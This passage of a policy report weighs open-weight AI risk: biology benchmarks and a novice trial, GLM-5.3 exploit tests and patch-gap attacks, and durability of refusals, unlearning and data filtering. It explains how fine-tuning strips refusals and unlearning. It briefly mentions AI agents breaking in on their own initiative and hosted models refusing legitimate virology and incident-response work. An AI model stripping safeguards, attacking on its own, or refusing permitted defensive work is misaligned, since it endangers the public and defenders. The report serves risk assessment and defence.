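| General molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology troubleshooting, text questions only | 21.1% | 50.5% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 60% | 61% (Beam) |

On the human pathogens test, even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%, well above the experts. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the closed models of mid-2025 averaged 41.1% when working alone. The comparison is rough because Reflection AI used a newer set of questions, but the open models of 2026 appear to know at least as much practical pathogen biology as the closed models that Hong and colleagues gave their novices. Reflection AI's results show no clear lead for GLM-5.3 over GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 scored 37.5% on the advanced research problems,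 about the same as Beam, so its jump in hacking ability may not have come with a similar jump in biology.

Models do worse on tasks that resemble the day-to-day running of an experiment. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) uses 149 cases in which scientists changed a published procedure during real work, and tests whether models can make the change and adjust every later step it affects. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. A model that makes the change but fails to adjust the later steps could delay a novice by weeks, whereas an expert would probably catch the mistake.

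Government testers have published less about biology than about hacking. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 focused on hacking. CAISI included sensitive biology questions in its assessment of GLM-5.2, but it measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models and fewer than the other Chinese ones. Published tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI tested the model with its refusals intact, so an attacker could get at least as much from it as CAISI did.

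Open-weight models vary widely in how often they are trained to refuse dangerous biology requests. Reflection AI gave the models 398 high-risk biology requests that they should have refused. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, but no other model refused more than 35.9%. The developers of these three models have therefore done better than those whose models SecureBio tested earlier, with little loss to ordinary users, since Beam still answered 97.2% of harmless biology questions.

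The comparison did not cover Muse Spark Open, and Meta's announcement included no biology scores for it. This is an important gap because Meta was concerned about an earlier version.

### Twenty novices and one high score

Reflection AI also tested Beam and Kimi K3 with people. It recruited 20 participants with no scientific background and no more than an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a past pandemic virus, and did no laboratory work. Outside specialists had listed 14 things a sound plan would contain, and an expert marked the plans against that list.

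Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, and so did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material help.

The trial can't support that conclusion. It had no internet-only group, so it can't measure what either model added. Reflection also doesn't mention removing the models' refusals for the trial, which is the first thing an attacker would do. The high score is the most interesting result, because nearly all the danger comes from a few unusually capable or persistent people. If one beginner in ten could write a fairly good plan in five hours, the risk would be serious even if the typical beginner made no progress. With a group this small, the true share of beginners who could do so might be anywhere from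 well under 1% to more than 40%. The person who scored high may also have been lucky, or known more than the others. A trial with a few hundred people, unrestricted models and an internet-only group would be much more useful. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Have open models passed the 2025 safeguard level?

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began applying stricter biology safeguards to their best models because they couldn't rule out that the models would significantly help a novice. Anthropic relied partly on its own trials, in which novices with AI did notably better at planning how to acquire a weapon. Zhang and colleagues point out that such trials involved only around eight to ten people.

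By the same standard, several open-weight models have probably passed that level. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, the successor to a model that OpenAI had already treated as past its threshold. GLM-5.2 answered 91.4% of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 92.9% for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 outscored GLM-5.2's successor on the advanced biology problems. The developers of any of these models would find it hard to rule out what Anthropic couldn't rule out for Claude Opus 4.

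But the level may matter less than it seemed to in 2025. Some participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, both without the filters that those safeguards rely on. They completed the core tasks no more often than participants without the models. Once a model passes the level, its developer can no longer show that it is safe, but the model may still not enable an ordinary person to carry out a biological attack.

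Nobody has reported a pandemic that an open-weight model helped to cause, but this is almost no evidence either way. If Greenblatt was right that such models add between 0.1% and 0.33% to the yearly chance of a pandemic, there was at least a 99.6% chance that they would cause none in their first year. Waiting for a pandemic to test his estimate could take centuries, though one could also happen next month.

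Releasing one more model at this level probably adds very little risk. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because the model is no more capable than others that people can already download, and the scores mostly support this. Beam does have the highest score on the human pathogens test, double that of the experts, so this method can count a model as adding nothing even when it beats every rival on a worrying test. The rating is still reasonable for Beam because the closest rival scored less than a percentage point lower. The decision that mattered was the earlier release of the first open-weight model to reach this level, and no developer seems to have announced that it was taking that step.

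Open weights would add more risk if the model could reliably coach a novice through the laboratory work. No published evidence shows that an open-weight model can do this, but the only large trial used older models, and exam scores no longer distinguish models that can from models that can't. A developer whose model is clearly stronger than Kimi K3 in biology shouldn't treat the 2025 trial as evidence that the model is safe to release.

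### Biological design models

Some open-weight models work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary language. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, can predict the effects of changes to a DNA sequence and write new sequences, and ESM3 designs proteins. Researchers use such tools to develop drugs and vaccines. The same tools might help an expert make a biological agent more dangerous than any in nature, so they affect how bad an attack could be more than how many people could attempt one. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data.

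These tools are hard to use without training, but a chatbot might operate them for a novice. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested this with seven open and closed models. Many chose a suitable tool for a simple job about 80% of the time, but all did worse when the job was part of a realistic project. The models could run ESM3 and a second tool for basic exercises, but most sometimes failed, often because they mishandled data.

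Giving the models more biological detail didn't reliably help, so even an expert might find it hard to get consistent results. The closed models often refused, especially when a task involved viruses. These refusals provide some protection against misuse, but they also give legitimate virologists a reason to prefer open-weight models.

Lee and colleagues studied only the first steps of using a design tool, and a design can't harm anyone until someone makes it. Biosecurity researchers are probably most worried at present about well-equipped teams using these tools, and such teams may not need a chatbot to run them. Over 1,100 biological tools have been released since 2019, so withholding one chatbot would do little to control them.

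### How quickly defences can respond

Screening by DNA synthesis companies is the defence that can work soonest, because a company can refuse a suspicious order on the day it arrives. It also withholds DNA, which advice alone can't replace. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial didn't face this obstacle because the researchers supplied their materials.

Getting every company to screen orders is much slower. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that do. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the policy. Even a strict American rule would not bind companies elsewhere, and an attacker needs only one supplier that screens poorly or not at all.

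Early detection doesn't prevent an attack, but it lets health officials respond while the outbreak is smaller. If infections double every four days, spotting the outbreak two weeks earlier leaves officials with about one-eleventh as many infections to deal with (2^3.5 ≈ 11). Routine sequencing of samples from hospitals, airports and sewage could provide that warning even for a virus nobody has seen before. It works only if governments keep funding it through the years when it finds nothing.

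Vaccines take longer. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. At the same doubling rate, one infection would become more than 33 million in 100 days (25 doublings) if nothing slowed the spread. Even if a vaccine met the 100-day target, people would need other ways to contain the outbreak until then. AI may shorten the design stage, but trials, manufacturing and delivery would still take time.

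Good masks and germicidal lights don't depend on identifying the virus, so they can protect people from the first day of an outbreak, but governments have to buy and install them beforehand. Governments could stockpile masks for essential workers fairly quickly. Fitting lights in enough schools, offices and hospitals would take years, and developers will release many more generations of open-weight models in that time.

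## Do open weights help cyber attackers more than defenders?

Software defenders can respond much faster than vaccine makers, because a patch can reach millions of computers within days at almost no cost. Open weights might therefore do more good than harm in cybersecurity, even if not in biology.

The answer depends on whether defenders can find flaws and get patches installed before attackers exploit them. A model that helps a maintainer find a flaw can also help a criminal find it, and the maintainer's patch doesn't protect users until they install it.

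### Finding, fixing and installing

When a widely used program has a security flaw, its maintainers have to find it, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything else, and publish it. Hospitals, banks and households then have to install the fix, and each machine stays vulnerable until they do.

Attackers, too, must complete several steps. They have to find a weakness and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, which Epoch AI treats as separate steps. Anthropic points out that they also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and money.

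Maintainers can usually fix a flaw without building an exploit, although a working exploit is good proof that the flaw is serious. Improvements in a model's ability to find flaws therefore help both sides, while improvements in its ability to build exploits mostly help attackers. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June and found a major advance in building exploits and a less certain one in finding flaws.

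Defenders have a large advantage because each fix takes a flaw away from every attacker at once. If a model can find only a limited number of flaws in a program, maintainers who search first will eventually leave attackers with very few. But programmers keep writing new code, which introduces more flaws.

Commey expresses the balance between offence and defence as a ratio, α/β. Here α is the harm that attackers do with each unit of capability, and β is the harm that defenders prevent with each unit of theirs. In the simplest version of Commey's model, a release changes the total harm by

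α × attackers' gain in capability − β × defenders' gain in capability

so it reduces harm if the defenders' gain is more than α/β times the attackers' gain. In the earlier example, where sophisticated attackers took six months to find a substitute for a withheld model and defenders took two years, release added over four times as much to the defenders at the one-year mark. It would then reduce harm at that point unless α/β was also above four. Opportunistic attackers, who gain the full amount, would make the result worse.

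Nobody has measured α/β, and it's unlikely to have a single value. It should be low for a browser that updates itself every week and high for a hospital machine that nobody has updated in years. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, whose work Commey builds on, list two factors that affect whether publishing AI research favours attackers or defenders: whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a fix. Defenders' ability to do this varies enormously between organisations.

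### How good is GLM-5.3 at hacking?

The best test of these ideas so far is GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published on 28 August 2026 after a two-week delay for safety checks. Several organisations with different interests have evaluated it.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, called a Chinese model the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. The US government wants American AI companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, so it might be tempted to exaggerate either how dangerous the model is or how far it trails American ones.

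Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, produced working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells closed models, and evidence that an open rival is dangerous helps its argument for keeping them closed. But it also has a commercial reason to make its own models look better than the competition, and here it reported that a free model had nearly caught up.

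Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, almost missed this ability. It tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and some other browsers that runs JavaScript code. A model writes an exploit, the test software runs it, and the model earns up to 16 points depending on how much control the exploit gains. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points at first, less than its predecessor GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute corrected how its software passed information to the model, the average rose to 8.34.

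| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Tasks where it reached the highest level of control | Tasks where it reached one of the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

The institute retested only the two GLM models, so Opus 4.8 might also have done better with the corrected software. CAISI got a higher average for GLM-5.3, about 9.8, by counting the best of three attempts at each task. At advertised prices, the whole test cost the institute about $679, or $17 a task.

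Four weeks earlier, the same institute had reported that advanced exploit writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this finding on GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 had already been available for a month, so the finding was out of date when it was published. A government that relied on it would have underestimated a danger that already existed.

The institute also explained why GLM-5.3's high score doesn't show that the model can break into a real browser. The test ran V8 on its own, without the protections that surround it in Chrome. The flaws were public, so the model may have seen descriptions of them, or even finished exploits, during training. Because the test used only public flaws, it also can't show whether the model can find unknown ones.

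Irregular, an AI security firm, planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Code that the model had memorized in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined. Irregular had seen the same thing in closed models (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Test scores on famous open-source programs may therefore exaggerate how well these models would find flaws in code that wasn't in their training data, such as a bank's private software.

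Irregular's main test was closer to a real attack. In 13 scenarios based on real incidents, GLM-5.3 had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three scenarios at least once and refused none. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate and somewhat different test. Irregular presumably benefits when companies worry about AI hacking, but three out of 13 is a modest result, which makes it less likely that the firm exaggerated the threat.

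Despite their different interests, these testers broadly agree that GLM-5.3 can write exploits about as well as the best closed model of last spring but is much less reliable at carrying out a whole attack. An expert could make good use of it today by taking over when the model gets stuck, which a beginner usually can't do.

### When a fix helps the attacker

Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it corrects, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. This used to be slow. In a 2020 analysis that Anthropic cites, the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. Mythos Preview has since built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help.

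Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an open-weight model could do this too. They work for Epoch AI, which has no model of its own to sell. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, so even people who install every update immediately are exposed for a while, a period security researchers call the patch gap. Using only information public when each version came out, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who merely visited a malicious web page.

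Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most two days, with the fastest taking 12 hours. But Ament and colleagues had first spent more than $100,000 on experiments and on building a realistic test environment. They say their set-up imitates an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. That seems to understate the resources needed, since few such hackers have $100,000 to spend on preparation. A hacker who obtained someone else's finished set-up would need only the $1,000 per attack.

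The team also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, but these failed. They warn that such attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open model.

A rough calculation shows how much the speed of exploitation matters. Assume that half of the users who still lack a fix install it each week, or every 13 weeks at slower organisations. The table gives the share of users still exposed when the first exploit appears.

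| How quickly users install fixes | Exploit takes four weeks | Exploit takes two days |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining users each week | 6% | 82% |
| Half of the remaining users every 13 weeks | 81% | 98% |

Faster exploits do the most harm to users who patch promptly. When attackers needed a month to exploit a flaw, nearly all of these users patched in time, while most slow patchers were exposed anyway. This fits Sanabria's observation that attackers still get in through flaws that are years old. A new open-weight model may therefore change less than expected for a badly run town council and more than expected for a well-run company.

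To address this, Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, then get them to users faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, but even that may be too slow. These changes are inconvenient, particularly for open-source projects that work in public, but they take months at most and, unlike new medicines, don't require clinical trials.

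It isn't obvious how much of this danger comes from open weights in particular. Epoch's team used GLM-5.3 through hosted services, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused or blocked the work, though they could start doing so.

Ament and colleagues don't say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall. They measured one thing that attackers can do and didn't look for a comparable gain for defenders.

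### What defenders have gained

The largest known gain for defenders came from a closed model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model. The organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reported that early access had helped Mozilla identify 271 of them in a version of Firefox released in April.

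Project Glasswing is good evidence that AI helps defenders, but it doesn't show that defenders need open weights. Anthropic gave participants supervised access to a strong model months before the public had it. Publishing the weights in April would have given the model to many more defenders, but it would have eliminated the participants' head start.

Firefox also shows the limits of a head start. Six months after Mozilla found those 271 vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3, a free model, could still help break into successive versions of the browser. The later attacks relied on a flaw that Mozilla didn't know about until Epoch's researchers reported it. Mozilla's fix, released on 27 October, should make similar attacks harder. So GLM-5.3 helped defenders here too, because the first people known to have found the flaw with it were honest.

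Z.ai has also used GLM-5.3 for defence. It reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)). The flaws were in operating systems, browser engines and network software, among other places. Z.ai wants to sell its model and chose which results to publish, and some of the reported flaws may not have been fixed yet. Even so, the 40-year-old flaws show that cheap automated searching can find problems that human inspection has missed.

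On CyberGym, a test based on real vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored higher than the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did worse than Western models on other security tests. This pattern is fairly good for defenders, who most need help finding flaws. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), an article first published by Wired, suggests that the model could be very useful to companies that want a cheaper way to check their systems. The price probably matters even more to volunteers who maintain small but widely used programs.

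After hosted models refused to help, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 on their own hardware to analyse the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Running the model themselves also let them avoid sending sensitive records to another company during an emergency. The misuse-only assumption excludes AI agents that attack on their own initiative, but hosted models would also have refused to help a security team investigating a human intruder.

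GLM-5.2 is much worse at building exploits than GLM-5.3, but reading the records of an attack doesn't require the ability to carry one out. The incident is therefore a strong argument for having some capable open-weight model available and a much weaker one for publishing each new model that is better at attacking.

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks access is only part of the problem. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that defenders need to adopt AI throughout their work, and that the companies selling them security products need the best models too. He would accept attackers sometimes reaching hosted models as a result. He also wrote in June that defenders had been fixing the flaws they found with AI far faster than attackers had been exploiting new ones, but he gave no figures, and GLM-5.3 had not yet come out.

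### The first nine weeks

In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert argued that little had visibly changed. He thought that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". There would have been more attacks, but he expected the danger to grow faster rather than jump to a new level. He said opponents of open weights had in effect predicted unprecedented harm, and it would soon be clear whether they were right.

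*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, including PHP2Shell and one involving GitLab, which people began calling "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance was reported on 29 October to have paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain.

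On 30 October, within a month of making his claim, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by it but was nervous. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and he gave more credit to safety advocates who had predicted a period of instability. He still thought some of them had exaggerated, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. So far, he wrote, the chaos had affected only those running large digital products. Lambert generally favours open models and says he isn't a cyber expert.

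Much of what people called Black October consisted of disclosures, not attacks. More disclosures can be a good sign, because maintainers who search harder will find and fix more vulnerabilities. Lambert expects the number of disclosures to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. But each fix opens another patch gap, so more disclosures also give attackers more opportunities.

Real attacks also seem to have increased, since Lambert mentions a rise in reported hacks. Binance's loss would be among the most serious if confirmed, but Lambert warns against reading much into it because thieves have been robbing cryptocurrency companies for years.

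Very few attacks have been publicly linked to open-weight models. According to 日本時事新聞, Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions a reported case in which attackers installed such models on cloud systems they had taken over. This confirms that criminals use them, but it doesn't show that the models let them do anything new. The October disclosures and the suspected theft from Binance aren't by themselves evidence that GLM-5.3 or any other open model was involved, because closed models were improving over the same months and far more people were looking for flaws.

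The shortage of proven cases is weak evidence of safety, however, because attackers who run their own models are hard to catch. Saxe explains that people who used hosted models for hacking had to worry that the provider's logs could later reveal their methods and targets. Someone running a private copy of GLM-5.2 on eight specialised chips in a warehouse has no provider keeping logs. If investigators can trace misuse of closed models more easily, published cases will make open models look safer than they are.

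Nine weeks is also a short time. Criminals have to learn to use a new model and build tools around it, and victims often don't discover a break-in until long afterwards. Lambert's early October claim came after less than six weeks, which was too soon to settle the matter either way.

### What a catastrophic cyberattack would take

Nothing reported by the end of October comes close to the scale of a pandemic. Greenblatt values a life at $1 million to $10 million, so a theft of $5 billion would equal the loss of 500 to 5,000 lives. It would take 20 such thefts a year to reach $100 billion, the lower end of his estimate for biology. Theft also mostly transfers wealth, whereas a pandemic destroys it.

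To kill very large numbers of people, attackers would have to disable services that keep people alive, such as electricity, water or hospitals, across a wide area and prevent repairs until backup supplies ran out. A file-stealing attack on a browser falls far short of that. Engineers can often restore a system from backups or run it by hand. Equipment also varies between power stations and between waterworks, so a method that works on one may fail on another.

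AI could weaken some of these protections. A group that once had enough skilled people to attack one utility might use AI agents to attack dozens at once. This would be easier if many utilities used software with the same flaw. Attackers could also cause catastrophic economic damage without many deaths by shutting down payments or logistics across a large country for weeks.

A security specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* argues that cheap open-weight hacking tools will hit industrial and building control systems hardest, because their owners often don't know what equipment they have and seldom update it. Security companies have products to sell, so they may overstate this, but the reasoning is sound. A few months' head start does little to protect a machine that its owner updates once in ten years. The ratio α/β is therefore probably worst where an attack could do the most harm.

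States already have skilled hackers and can find substitutes for a withheld model, but most also have something to lose from retaliation. Open weights would make a bigger difference if they let a small group that doesn't fear retaliation carry out a complex attack without experts. GLM-5.3 succeeded in three of 13 scenarios, which suggests that open-weight models can't yet make that possible, especially since people monitor real networks.

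Closed models are much closer. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). GPT-6 Astra has since completed nine of Irregular's ten scenarios. If open-weight models keep trailing by the four to seven months that AISI measured, somebody could publish one as capable as GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. The mostly reassuring record of GLM-5.3's first nine weeks would be a poor guide to what people could do with such a model.

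## Can dangerous abilities be kept out of released weights?

If a developer could release a model that was good at everything except helping people make weapons, and nobody could cheaply train it to do that too, much of the dispute over open weights would disappear. Advocates of open release would get a capable model that nobody can switch off, and it would stay below biosecurity researchers' danger threshold. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who worries about open weights more than most executives, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

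Developers can try to keep dangerous abilities out of released weights by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, by training it so that its safeguards survive later modification, or by leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Leaving the material out has worked best by a wide margin, but undoing it can still cost less than $100 in computing.

### Why refusals don't last

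Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in the weights, so fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can make the model comply with harmful requests again. According to Tse and colleagues, an attacker can get the model itself to write these examples with the right prompts. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident. Thinking Machines cites research showing that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, which may be why so little retraining undoes it.

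Refusals may still deter some opportunistic attackers. Someone without suitable hardware has to use a hosted copy, which usually still has its refusals and may have filters as well. But anyone with the hardware can download a copy with the refusals removed. Refusals therefore mainly stop people who are impulsive or don't know about those copies, and such people are probably also the least likely to complete a biological attack. Developers should include refusals, since they cause ordinary users little inconvenience, but should not rely on them much when deciding whether to publish a model that could help start a pandemic.

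### Training a model to resist modification

Some researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. One approach, called unlearning, trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, for example by scrambling its internal activity when it processes text about a dangerous subject. Other methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training, so the model learns to withstand it.

The results have been disappointing. The inventors of these defences often report that they survive thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues write that the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. (A step is one small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.) Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on as few as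 ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

Unlearning probably fails so easily because it hides knowledge instead of removing it. Fine-tuning then only has to make the knowledge accessible again, which takes much less training than teaching it from scratch.

### "Deep Ignorance"

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), mainly by researchers at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether it works better never to teach the model the material. The researchers trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

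Their full filter had two stages. For the first, they used one of Meta's Llama models to compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. A simple program searched the training data for these terms and passed every document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. In the second stage, a small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, sorted the worrying documents from ordinary biology among the remainder. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

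For most of the training data, however, O'Brien and colleagues used only the word search and removed everything it flagged. This was 8.4% of the documents, many of them harmless. In one version, they also applied the second stage to the data for the last part of training, which reduced the share of documents removed there from 9.4% to 5%.

They tested the models on questions about weapons-related biology that isn't hazardous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test that didn't show the models the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't appear to harm the models' general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension or knowledge of school and college biology.

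O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of material they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models that relied on safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly eroded circuit breaking, a leading safeguard of that kind, but didn't restore any of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

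Filtering is therefore much more durable than the alternatives, but it is still cheap to undo. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.1% of the original training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack would take about ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

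They think good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The team that made the documents and test questions they used, along with similar sets for other kinds of weapon, reported spending over $200,000. An attacker could save some of that money by using published papers, but would need enough expertise to choose the right ones.

Filtering gave no protection when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude to write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could see the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complemented filtering, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

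The team also tried teaching the models false information about dangerous biology, hoping this would make the truth harder to learn. It didn't work, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

### Filtering by Anthropic and OpenAI

The same month, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers chose a much smaller model. When they used Sonnet as a second check on what the smaller model had flagged, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful subjects than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that Sonnet had looked accurate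 only because they tested it on AI-written documents, which differ from real ones.

With the best filter, the score on harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter cut the model's margin over chance by a third, with no significant loss in other subjects. But the unfiltered model had very little of this knowledge to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about models that outscore experts. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

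But Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss, whose larger version is many times the size of the models in "Deep Ignorance". The way OpenAI filtered the data may explain the failure. Casper and colleagues complain that companies often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering, so outsiders can't tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

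### Stronger methods in 2026

Removing whole documents from training data means either losing useful text or leaving dangerous passages in. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a 30-fold cut in computing. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did slightly worse in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

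Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by making their models worse at medicine during training. They removed medical documents from the training data, then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train each model on before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

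| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Attacking the largest model took 20 times longer with suppression than with document filtering alone, and suppression had little effect on general ability. But two million tokens is only about as much text as 15 long books. The figures aren't directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in "Deep Ignorance", because a model can probably learn to imitate the style of medical papers sooner than it can learn the facts needed to answer questions. When the attack ended, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered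 one.

Another method is to train the model so that dangerous knowledge is stored in a part the developer can delete. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models with small removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. When a model trained on virology text, most of what it learned went into the virology module. Deleting that module reduced the model's ability in virology about as much as filtering did, and fine-tuning was about as slow to restore it. Modules worked better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data, which matters because no real filter catches everything.

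With this method, a developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to verified virologists through a hosted service. Turner, the biodefence specialist whom AI models refused to help, could then get that help without everyone else getting it too. Amodei has said the method may be promising. AE Studio developed it with Anthropic. Anthropic hasn't used it in any Claude model and notes that the experiments measured how well models predict text, not how well they do real tasks.

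Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that removal became more effective as models grew. Without the virology module, a large model fell further behind a complete model of the same size than a small one did, but it was still better at virology than a small model that also lacked the module. Because danger thresholds concern a model's absolute ability, a large enough model might cross one even after its developer had removed the module.

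The models in these experiments are also much smaller than current ones. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the models in "Deep Ignorance". Filtering may well keep getting more effective up to that size, but it is too far beyond the data for the trend to be reliable.

Filtering looks weakest for biological design models, whose developers already use it. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins about the same. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, at least tripling from 650 million to 3 billion parameters. But most protein sequences are public, so an attacker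 wouldn't have to spend much on finding data. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the most sensitive data may also be necessary.

### Can a model recover what its developer left out?

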